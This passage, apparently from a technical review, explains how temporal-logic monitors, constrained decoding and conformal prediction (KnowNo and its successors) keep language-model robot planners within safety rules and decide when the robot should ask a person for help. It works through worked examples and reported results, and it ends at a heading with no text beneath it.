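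Yidou-Weng and colleagues also found that constraints helped a stronger model less. Meta-Ctrl raised VirtualHome success by 69 points for Llama 3 8B but by only 12 for gpt-oss-20B, and gpt-oss-20B's success on the BEHAVIOR action tasks stayed at 40%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) similarly reports that small models benefit more than large ones in code generation when the constraint matches the intended result.

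### Rules about the order of events

Many safety rules concern the order of events rather than the preconditions of one action. Linear temporal logic can express these rules precisely by adding terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the rule "enter the living room before the bathroom" becomes "not in the bathroom until in the living room". Software can convert this formula into an automaton that tracks the robot's actions.

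*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used this method to monitor a planner built on GPT-4. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into formulas, and an expert checks the result. If the planner proposes an action that would break a rule, the monitor blocks it. A mask alone doesn't show the planner why the action was wrong, so the system also adds an explanation to the prompt. In one example, a robot on its way to the toilet first proposes walking to the bathroom. The monitor explains that the robot must visit the living room first. After the second proposal, the monitor explains that the robot must visit the bedroom before the living room. The third proposal follows both rules.

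The researchers tested 20 tasks in VirtualHome with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order of rooms, and the other also covered household objects. A run counted as safe if it broke no rule and as successful if it reached the goal, even if it broke a rule.

| Method | Safe, rooms | Successful, rooms | Safe, objects | Successful, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
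| Expert-checked rules in the prompt | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt was not enough for GPT-4, although newer models may follow them better. Translation errors weaken the guarantee because a wrong formula can permit an unsafe action or block a necessary one. Both safety and success fell in the test with unchecked formulas.

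In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to reduce translation errors by voting. A language model paraphrases the person's command 20 times, and a fine-tuned model writes ten formulas for each version. A program groups formulas that mean the same thing and selects the largest group. Wu and colleagues argue that this gives high confidence if a single translation is right more than half the time. That would hold if the errors were independent, but a model that misreads a phrase once may misread it the same way in most of the 200 formulas.

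SELP then masks any action from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state. In one example, a drone's planner gives landmarks A, B and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04. Going to A would break the rule, so A's probability becomes zero and B's rises to 0.19 / 0.25 = 0.76. The mask prevents dead ends but does not account for the length of the remaining route. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the planner on fast, valid plans. In one case, this cut the simulated flight from 552 to 360 seconds. Across the drone tasks, SELP improved the rate of completed, rule-following plans by 10.8% over the best earlier planner.

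### Constraints on the robot's movements

Newer work applies similar constraints to models that choose movements directly. It often uses signal temporal logic, which adds distances and deadlines, as in "reach the charger within 60 steps". *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced SafeDec, a method of this kind that needs no retraining. SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, which is enough to keep a robot out of a forbidden room but not to get it to a charger in time.

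Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, look further ahead. For each movement the robot could make next, a program simulates that movement and then the actions of a separate "guide" policy trained only to satisfy the rule. If the simulated path satisfies the rule, the movement stays available. The program then finds the new set of probabilities that differs least from the robot model's own while giving zero to every unavailable movement. The solution is simple:

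new probability = old probability / total old probability of the available movements

This is the same calculation as in a grammar mask, so it makes the smallest possible change to each movement, but not necessarily to the whole route. The program also blocks movements to any position from which the guide cannot satisfy the rule, even if a better guide could.

Yüksel and Aksaray tested three robot models in simulation. Each robot had to find a laptop while following a rule to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others. Without constrained decoding, the models never satisfied the rule. With it, they satisfied the rule in all 200 runs of every version but found the laptop less often.

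| Robot model | Found laptop, no constraint | Found laptop, first guide | Found laptop, second guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most, perhaps because it learned only by imitating expert routes and the constraint pushed it into unfamiliar positions. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that rule-following must be perfect if the guide can satisfy the rule from the start and the simulated movements match the real ones exactly. Their tests met both conditions, which makes the perfect rule-following less surprising.

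Training can also teach a model to follow such rules. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language-action model the formula as an extra input and trained it on flights that satisfied or broke various rules. In simulated drone flights, the trained model satisfied the rules 25 to 41 percentage points more often than the original model, and success on the main task fell by at most 1.8 points. This method needs no simulation of future movements during a flight, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular flight will satisfy the rules.

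### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees assume that the robot's skills have their intended effects. In the tests above, Meta-Ctrl wrote its whole plan without feedback. If the robot pulls at the dishwasher door and it stays shut, the automaton has already recorded the door as open, and the plan continues to "put the mug in the dishwasher". SayCan had the same problem with failed skills. A success detector could correct the record, but its errors would then enter the automaton. When Yang and colleagues tested the Safety Chip on a real robot, they assumed that no mechanical failures would occur.

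The automaton also needs a correct description of the room. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran three tasks 20 times each on a real arm. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans satisfied the encoded rules, and the robot completed the task in 51 trials. Perception failed in four of the other nine trials and execution in five. In *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) translate the whole instruction into temporal logic and compute a plan that is certain to satisfy the formula. Their robot succeeded on 79% of complex instructions, compared with 38% for a language-model planner. They report that misrecognised objects were the main source of error in locating objects.

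Finally, the rules and goals must express what the person wants. Another Meta-Ctrl demonstration involved taking tools out of two boxes and putting them on shelves. Llama 3 8B alone moved the boxes, while Meta-Ctrl moved the tools because its goal named the pliers and the screwdriver. If the goal had named the boxes, Meta-Ctrl would have moved the boxes with the same guarantee. When a request has several plausible meanings, someone still has to choose the goal. KnowNo has the robot ask a person, and provides a statistical guarantee on how often the right action is among the options it considers.

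## How does KnowNo decide when to ask for help?

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has a robot ask for help whenever the language model gives more than one next step a probability above a set threshold. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The instruction fits both, but only the plastic bowl is safe to heat. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl to use. KnowNo sets the threshold using several hundred earlier tasks with known answers. If certain assumptions hold, the robot then chooses the right action, alone or with help, at least as often as a target rate the user picks.

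### Planning as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo queries the language model twice for each step. The first prompt contains a few worked examples, a list of the objects in view and the person's instruction, and the model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The second prompt shows the five lettered options and asks for the correct letter. The program then reads the model's probability for each letter as the next token and rescales the five probabilities to add up to 1.

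With invented numbers, the result for the two bowls could look like this:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A) put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 |
| B) put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 |
| C) put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.07 |
| D) an option not listed here | 0.05 |
| E) put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 |

This format avoids two weaknesses of SayCan's language scores. Every answer is one token long, so a command's length no longer affects its score, and the worked examples encourage options that differ in meaning, not just in wording. The fifth option covers any action the model failed to list, and if it is the right one, the person supplies the missing action.

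The letter probabilities can still be badly wrong. The model may give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.48 when people who give this instruction want it much more or less often than that. If the robot simply asked for help whenever no option reached 0.5, its success rate would therefore be unpredictable. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to choose a threshold that meets the user's target success rate.

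### Conformal prediction with 19 examples

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. KnowNo follows the usual version, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains. Suppose the user allows the robot to be wrong in 20% of tasks.

The method starts with calibration examples, which are tasks whose right answers people have already recorded. This invented case has 19 of them. For each one, the program notes the probability that the language model gave to the right option and subtracts it from 1. The result is the nonconformity score, which is low if the model favoured the right option and high if it favoured a wrong one. In order, the 19 scores are

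0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, **0.70**, 0.79, 0.88, 0.95

The threshold is a quantile of these scores, meaning a value that a chosen share of them do not exceed. With n examples and an error allowance of ε, its position in the list is

(n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up if necessary

Here that is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the 16th smallest score is 0.70.

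For a new task, the prediction set contains every option with a nonconformity score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. The plastic bowl, with a probability of 0.48, and the metal bowl, with 0.37, are both in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl by name and the model had given that option 0.85, no other option could have reached 0.30, so the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

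The robot asks more often when the target is stricter. With a 10% allowance, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.88, so every option with a probability of at least 0.12 stays in the set. The robot would then ask even if one option had a probability of 0.85 and another had 0.13. With an allowance below 5%, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist, so the set must include all five options and the robot asks every time.

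### Why coverage does not depend on a good model

Coverage is how often the prediction set contains the correct action. To see why it reaches 80% in this example, imagine computing the nonconformity score of the right option in the new task. If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). The right option stays in the set if its score is no higher than the 16th smallest calibration score, which is true for 16 of the 20 places:

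P(right option is in the set) = 16/20 = 0.80

This argument does not depend on the probabilities being accurate. Suppose a language model is badly overconfident and often gives the right option a probability of only 0.03. It will make the same mistake on the calibration examples, which raises their nonconformity scores. The threshold then allows options with much lower probabilities, so the sets get larger.

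Good coverage can therefore come with useless sets. If the model's probabilities were random noise, each option would have an 80% chance of staying in the set, so the robot would present four of the five options on average. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any scores, but the scores largely determine how useful the sets are. Conformal prediction measures how low the right option tends to score and makes the robot ask for help often enough to compensate, but it doesn't change how the language model ranks the options.

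The 80% figure is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky sample of 19 tasks could give a threshold that is too strict or too loose. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, the coverage from one such sample has a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which reduces the standard deviation to less than 2 points. They also aimed slightly above the target, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would give at least the promised coverage. By the same formula, a target of 85% means calibrating for about 89%.

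Coverage is also an average over tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which the sets always contain the right answer for one group, which makes up 90% of cases, and never for the other 10%. Coverage is still 90%. In a kitchen, the second group could be the few instructions that involve heat. A user who needs a certain success rate on dangerous tasks would have to calibrate for those tasks separately, with enough examples of each kind.

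### From coverage to completed tasks

With a person's help, the robot's success rate is at least as high as its coverage. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If it also contains others, the person picks the right one. The robot can fail only if the right option is missing. It then either carries out a wrong action or asks a question with no right answer, in which case the person stops it. If coverage is at least 85%, the robot therefore chooses correctly in at least 85% of tasks.

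Many requests have several acceptable answers. In one kitchen scenario, a person asks for a drink, and the counter has a bottled tea, a Red Bull and a Pepsi. For such requests, KnowNo treats the acceptable option with the highest probability as the right answer during calibration, so the set does not need to contain all three. In this scenario the set contained only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking.

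Tasks with several steps need a further change. With 80% coverage at each of three independent steps, a robot would get all three right only about 51% of the time. In reality, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. This breaks the ranking argument, which treats the examples as independent draws from one source.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one calibration example and scoring it by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. If those probabilities were 0.90, 0.45 and 0.80, the sequence has a confidence of 0.45 and a nonconformity score of 0.55. The program finds the threshold from these sequence scores in the usual way.

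During a new task, the program applies this one threshold at every step. If the threshold is again 0.30, all the right options in the sequence pass exactly when the least probable of them has a probability of at least 0.30. Coverage of the whole sequence is therefore the same as if the program had all the steps in advance.

All the earlier steps in a calibration sequence are correct, while a robot in use may make mistakes. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because as long as every set has contained the right option, the robot has taken the right steps, with help where necessary, and its situation matches the calibration data. The first time a set lacks the right option, the task counts as a failure, whatever the robot does next.

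However, covering a whole sequence requires higher coverage at each step. Three independent steps would need about 93% each to reach 80% overall, so the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) warn that the help rate can become prohibitively high, and they and others have developed methods to lower it.

### Simulated blocks and bowls

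In the simulation, a robot arm moved three blocks and three bowls in different colours. Ren and colleagues made the instructions vague in three ways and ran 200 trials of each kind, with a target success rate of 85%. The planner was PaLM 2-L, a Google language model.

| Type of vagueness | Example | Trials with a question | Average options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 1.18 |
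| Numeric | "a few blocks" | 79% | 2.17 |
| Spatial | "next to the green bowl" | 69% | 2.23 |

The robot rarely asked about unusual words for objects, probably because the model could work out that a "receptacle" was a bowl. It asked much more often when the person said "next to", because the phrase didn't specify whether they wanted the block on the left or the right.

The researchers compared KnowNo with several simpler methods. Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds the target. This would work if the probabilities were accurate, but it can add unnecessary options. If one option has a probability of 0.80 and the next has 0.10, Simple Set includes both for a target of 85%, whereas a threshold of 0.30 keeps only the first. Ensemble Set replaces the letter probabilities with the frequency of each answer over 20 prompts with different examples. Two other methods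 prompt the language model directly, one for a list of possible answers and the other for a label of "certain" or "uncertain".

Overall, KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the target. It also needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate, as much as 24% less on some of the more ambiguous tasks. Ensemble Set did well at some levels but took 20 times as much computation. Sometimes none of its 20 prompts produced the right answer, so no threshold could include it. The two direct methods did not let the user choose a success rate. When the model had to list the possible answers itself, success on the spatial tasks was only 35%.

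### Sorting food on a real table

The first main hardware study tested the multi-step version of KnowNo. A robot arm had to sort three toy foods onto two plates based on whether a simulated person liked them. The prompt included only some of the person's preferences. For example, it listed corn and pears as liked and pretzels as disliked, but did not include carrots or pizza. Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% and ran KnowNo and Simple Set 50 times each.

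| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options in the set | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo's rate of correct plans almost exactly matched its target. The close match is partly luck, since 50 trials give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the improvement over a robot that never asks is large. The robot completed nearly as many tasks as it planned correctly because its suction gripper failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials. The researchers had put clear tape on some of the bumpier toys, which helped.

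The robot asked for help in 92% of the 50 trials and still planned incorrectly in about 12. The task was designed to contain missing information, so the high help rate is unsurprising. A robot sorting a familiar person's shopping would presumably need to ask less often.

The comparison with Simple Set also favours Simple Set in one respect, because the researchers lowered its nominal target to 58% so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation. With a nominal target of 75%, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87% of the steps.

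### The office kitchen

In the second study, a mobile robot received single-step requests in an office kitchen. Some were clear, such as "bring me a Coke". Others required common sense, such as when a person mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, then asked the robot to throw "it" away because it was rotten. Others could be dangerous, such as the microwave instruction. The target was 85%.

| Method | Language model | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options in the set | Trials with a question |
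|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | PaLM 2-L | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No help | PaLM 2-L | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L, tuned to follow instructions | 86% | not tested | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 87% | not tested | 2.50 | 86% |

KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, short of the 85% target. The guarantee covers choosing an action but not carrying it out, and the robot's skills worked about 86% of the time. Since 0.87 times 0.86 is 0.75, failed skills explain nearly all of the gap between planning and completion. For some of the hardest actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers scripted the movements and supplied the objects' locations.

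The table also shows that smaller sets do not necessarily mean fewer questions. Tuning PaLM 2-L to follow instructions removed many sets of three or four options, but the robot still asked for help in 67% of trials. The person has fewer options to read but is interrupted just as often.

The 87% figure includes trials in which a person helped, so it is a poor measure of how reliable the robot was on its own. The robot acted without asking in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from trials where it didn't ask, it was wrong in about 39% of those trials. The true figure is probably lower, since some failures must have come after the robot asked a question whose options were all wrong. KnowNo's 85% target does not guarantee that the robot is right 85% of the time when it doesn't ask, though a user could easily read it that way.

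A correct plan also does not show that the robot recognised an ambiguous request. In one scenario with two sodas and two drawers, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards the top one. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the same set would have led to an error, and the guarantee allows such errors in up to 15% of tasks. AmbiK, a later benchmark, tests more directly whether ambiguous instructions can be detected from a planner's scores.

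The researchers also ran a small study with two robot arms, in which every instruction was ambiguous. For example, a person asked for a mango without saying which side of the table they were on, and each arm could reach only one side. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine.

### When the model prefers certain letters

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, tended to choose options D and E over A and B, regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached 87% correct plans with it, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% for PaLM 2-L. When the right action was option A, GPT-3.5 often gave it too little probability. Such cases in the calibration data lowered the threshold for keeping an option in the set, so more wrong options stayed in too. Conformal prediction is meant to compensate for this kind of bias, but as a result the person has to answer more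 questions.

The preferred letter varies with the model and the task. *Unveiling Selection Biases*, a 2024 study of this problem, tested models on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* found that GPT-3.5 chose B 33% of the time, although B was right only 25% of the time, and that a small Llama 2 model almost never chose A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces much of this bias to the option letters. Removing the letters reduced the bias noticeably, but shuffling them made little difference.

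KnowNo shuffles its options, which stops one kind of action from always getting a letter the model favours, but letter bias can still affect the answer to any single question. Some newer models have less of this bias. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, found little or no letter bias in GPT-4o, but Llama 3.3 seemed to favour the second option and DeepSeek V3 chose the last option less often than the others.

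KnowNo also needs access to the letter probabilities, which some companies do not provide. *API Is Enough* (2024) replaces them with how often the model gives each answer over repeated queries, plus two finer measures of uncertainty. Conformal prediction works with any score, but repeated queries take more time, and a right answer that the model never gives in those queries cannot enter the prediction set.

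### Similar future scenarios

The ranking argument requires new tasks and calibration tasks to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Ren and colleagues met this condition by drawing both sets of tasks at random from the same list of objects, instructions and goals. The condition may fail in a home, for example if the owner buys a gas stove or a guest phrases requests differently. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such violations are common and can leave coverage below the target.

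*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures, points out that sensors drift and hardware wears out. Successive measurements from a robot also tend to be related. For both reasons, the guarantee may not strictly hold in use.

Changing a language model setting such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, can also break the guarantee. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and the other three share the remaining 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, the first two options both qualify, so the robot asks for help. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the top two become about 0.71 and 0.29. The second option is now below the threshold, and the robot acts without asking, even though the task and model are the same.

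Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect with eight small language models on a multiple-choice exam. They also varied quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. Coverage averaged the intended 90% when the settings were the same during calibration and use, but fell to 64% on average and 51% in the worst case when they differed. These figures are for one low-temperature setting, and some other combinations caused little harm or even raised coverage. The study did not involve robots, but KnowNo's threshold relies on the same kind of probabilities, so changing the model or its settings requires recalibration. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

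### Perception, execution and truthful help

KnowNo's planner reads a written list of objects, and the guarantee depends on this list containing everything relevant. If an object detector misses the plastic bowl, the model may give the metal bowl a probability of 0.85, and the robot will put it in the microwave without asking. In the food-sorting study, the detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided using them together. Calibration could in principle account for detection errors if the calibration examples contained them as often as they normally occur, but Ren and colleagues left this for later work.

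Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call it unrealistic to assume that a robot can always carry out the chosen plan. Their system samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options remain after conformal prediction, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements.

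Yuan and colleagues found that the model's raw multiple-choice probabilities were much too confident when a request was ambiguous or the robot could not do the task. They therefore had the model first list what the person might want and estimate how likely each intention was. With this change, the system reached its 85% coverage target in simulation and on a real arm, and it asked fewer questions than the alternatives that also met the target. The system's guarantee still holds only if the descriptions of the robot's movements match what those movements would do.

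*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests possible thresholds more directly, on complete attempts at a task. It counts every failed attempt, whatever the cause, so a dropped bowl affects the threshold in the same way as a wrong plan.

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on the person answering every question truthfully and correctly, which the experiments assumed. In the food-sorting study, the robot asked for help at 58% of the steps, or about 1.7 times per trial if each of the three foods took one step. If the person answered 5% of these questions incorrectly, the success rate could fall by up to about nine percentage points. Someone who has to answer questions in nine trials out of ten may also become less attentive to them.

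## Can a robot ask less often and keep the guarantee?

Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a robot that asks about every step always has the right action among its options. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested CoFineLLM, a way of training planners to ask less. Before training, their small language model, Gemma 3 1B, was so often confident in a wrong action that conformal prediction kept all six possible actions in every prediction set. Coverage and the help rate were therefore both 100%.

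### Why better scores mean fewer questions

Suppose two planners both have a coverage target of 85%. With the first, the right option scores at least 0.30 in 85% of the calibration tasks, so the threshold is about 0.30. A second option often reaches that threshold too, so the robot has to ask for help. With the second planner, the right option scores at least 0.60 in 85% of the tasks. The scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so two options can never both reach 0.60, and the robot never asks, even though its coverage is the same as with the first planner.

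For the robot to ask less often and keep the guarantee, its scores have to separate right options from wrong ones more clearly. Multiplying every score by the same number would not help, because the threshold would change by the same factor.

In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) ran one planning method with three language models. The table gives the share of decisions for which a robot needed help.

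| Language model | Help rate, 90% target | Help rate, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 40% |

The procedure was the same each time, so the differences come from the models' scores.

### Retrieving explanations of similar cases

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, improve the scores by giving the language model worked explanations. First, people mark the acceptable options for several hundred tasks, and the model explains why those options are right. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three stored instructions closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. The model lists possible next steps and explains which ones fit. The program then reads the option probabilities and applies a threshold, as in KnowNo. In the example of the two bowls, a stored case about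 metal in microwaves could lower the metal bowl's probability.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks that emphasised safety, with a target of 85%. They also tried a version without conformal prediction, in which the model wrote the set of acceptable options itself.

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, model writes the set |
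|---|---|---|---|
| Right action in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear instructions that led to a question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong choices when the robot did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The explanations removed most of the unnecessary questions but did less to prevent mistakes. If all the rates describe the same tasks, the robot made an unaided mistake in about 8% of tasks with either conformal method. With KnowNo, it acted alone in 22.5% of tasks and was wrong in 35.3% of those. With introspective planning, it acted alone in 37% and was wrong in 21.6% of those. The error rate among unaided choices fell because the robot acted alone more often. Unsafe unaided actions did not become rarer either, occurring in 1.0% of tasks with KnowNo and 1.5% with introspective planning.

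The version without conformal prediction was much more accurate, although it gives no guarantee and the user cannot choose a success rate. This may be because KnowNo treats the options as mutually exclusive. If two options are both acceptable, the probability is split between them, and either may fall below the threshold. Liang and colleagues tried a version of conformal prediction that allows several right answers, but its prediction sets were too large to be useful.

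Introspective planning keeps all of KnowNo's assumptions, including that the person helping answers truthfully and that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Changing the stored explanations changes the scores, so the threshold has to be recalculated. The calibration tasks should also be different from the stored ones. Otherwise the program would retrieve their answers during calibration, and the scores would be better than in actual use.

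### Multiplying by feasibility

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, bring SayCan's product into the multiple-choice format:

combined score = probability of the option's letter × feasibility

Unlike SayCan, LAP needs no trained value functions. Its simplest feasibility score is 1 if every object named in the option is on the list of visible objects, and 0 otherwise. Another score is the probability that the language model answers "True" when prompted with whether the action is "possible and safe". A third averages an image model's confidence that each named object is present.

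In the microwave example, the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.37. Multiplying these by invented feasibility scores of 0.95 and 0.10 gives 0.46 and 0.04. Only the plastic bowl passes a threshold of 0.30, so the robot doesn't need to ask. In practice the threshold would need recalculating, because multiplying by feasibility also lowers the scores of correct options.

Mullen and Manocha used KnowNo's tasks and GPT-4. In simulation, the object check reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a 60% success rate. In a real kitchen, the object check combined with the "possible and safe" score reduced the help rate from 63% to 42% at a 70% success rate. The kitchen robot had no arm, so a person placed the chosen objects in its basket.

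These comparisons do not come with a guarantee, because Mullen and Manocha tried a range of thresholds and compared the methods at equal success rates, without calibrating a threshold in advance. A developer could still calibrate LAP's product in the usual way, under KnowNo's assumptions. But if the object check's list leaves out the right object or uses a different name for it, the right option scores zero. If this happens in more calibration tasks than the error allowance permits, the threshold falls to zero, every option passes and the robot always asks.

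### Training the planner to produce smaller sets

CoFineLLM changes the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right action but takes no account of the prediction set. CoFineLLM adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × set penalty

where λ controls the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the right action is already in the set, and it equals the amount by which the strongest wrong action exceeds the threshold. (The actual program uses a smooth approximation.) If the threshold is 0.30, the right action scores 0.55 and a wrong one scores 0.40, the penalty is 0.10. If the right action scores only 0.20, there is no penalty, and training concentrates on raising that score first. The program recalculates the threshold at intervals during training because the model keeps changing.

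Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world, where the planner had to find, pick up and move coloured objects.

| Target | Training | Coverage | Help rate | Missions without a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Ordinary loss | 98.7% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| 95% | CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 85% | Ordinary loss | 96.1% | 3.7% | 76.3% |
| 85% | CoFineLLM | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |

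Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop from the original 100% help rate. At the 95% target, the set penalty then removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. At the 85% target, only 3% of CoFineLLM's missions failed. At least 89% succeeded without any question, so the planner would have met the target even if it had never asked for help.

The researchers also tested the trained model on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, keeping the old threshold. Coverage was 98.1% and the help rate was 6.0%. This is encouraging because the guarantee does not cover such a change, but the four types of task stayed the same. Mullen and Manocha had less success with fine-tuning. When they trained GPT-3.5 to score options, help rates fell by less than 5% on average, and the robot needed more help with kinds of ambiguity missing from the training data.

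Fine-tuning changes the scores, so it always requires a new threshold. The calibration tasks should be ones the model has not trained on, because its scores may be better on familiar tasks than on new ones. CoFineLLM does not relax any other assumption behind the guarantee.

### Learning the nonconformity score

KnowNo uses the same formula for its nonconformity score in every task. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed formulas like this with a small neural network whose score also depends on the situation. The paper tests the network on route planning and image recognition, where the robot does not ask a person for help, so it reports no help rates.

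In route planning, the sensors may miss obstacles or misjudge the robot's position. Standard conformal prediction allows for these errors with one safety margin for the whole route. The network instead predicts a margin for each point from 20 features, such as the width of the passage. A calibration step then adds the same correction to every predicted margin. In simulated buildings, the robot reached its destination 91.5% of the time with these margins, compared with 87.8% with the single margin. They lengthened the route by 4.5%, compared with 12.2% for the single margin.

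The learned score also produced the smallest prediction sets in all five image-classification tests, but its coverage was between 88.0% and 89.9%, while most of the fixed scores reached about 90%. This may be partly because Kumar and colleagues set the threshold by averaging five neighbouring calibration scores, most of which come from below the usual position in the list. The resulting threshold tends to exclude slightly too many answers.

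The network can treat easy and hard cases differently, but new cases must still resemble the calibration data for the guarantee to hold. Kumar and colleagues calibrated on examples they had kept out of training. If the network kept learning during use, it would need new calibration data.

### Planning for several robots

KnowNo could treat a team as one robot that performs several actions at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the team's size. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 have about 5 × 10²¹. S-ATLAS, a planner by Wang, He and Kantaros, has the robots choose in turn, so 15 robots need only 420 scores per time step. Each robot's prompt includes the choices already made. Calibration works as in KnowNo's multi-step version, except that each sequence includes every robot's choices.

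With GPT-3.5 and teams of up to 15 robots in simulated homes, 94.6% of plans were correct at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The help rates in the earlier table are per decision. A plan for ten robots over ten steps contains 100 decisions, so a rate of 4.4% would still mean about four questions. In a smaller test of two robots using Llama 3 8B at a 90% target, the robots needed help with 8% of decisions, compared with 30% when the program scored joint actions.

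Before one of them interrupts a person, the robots can also choose their actions again in a different order. In one case, the first robot's set contained both going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that held it. When another robot chose first, its set contained only the fridge. Reordering removed the need for a question in two of the five cases tried. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the calibration missions also vary the order. This is doubtful if the robots keep reordering until the model's confidence is high, since that favours confident choices whether or not they are right. The main tests did not use reordering, so they do not show whether the guarantee holds with it.

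S-ATLAS removes the restriction to one robot. It still assumes a known, unchanging environment, skills that always work and people who answer correctly.

### Looking around instead of asking

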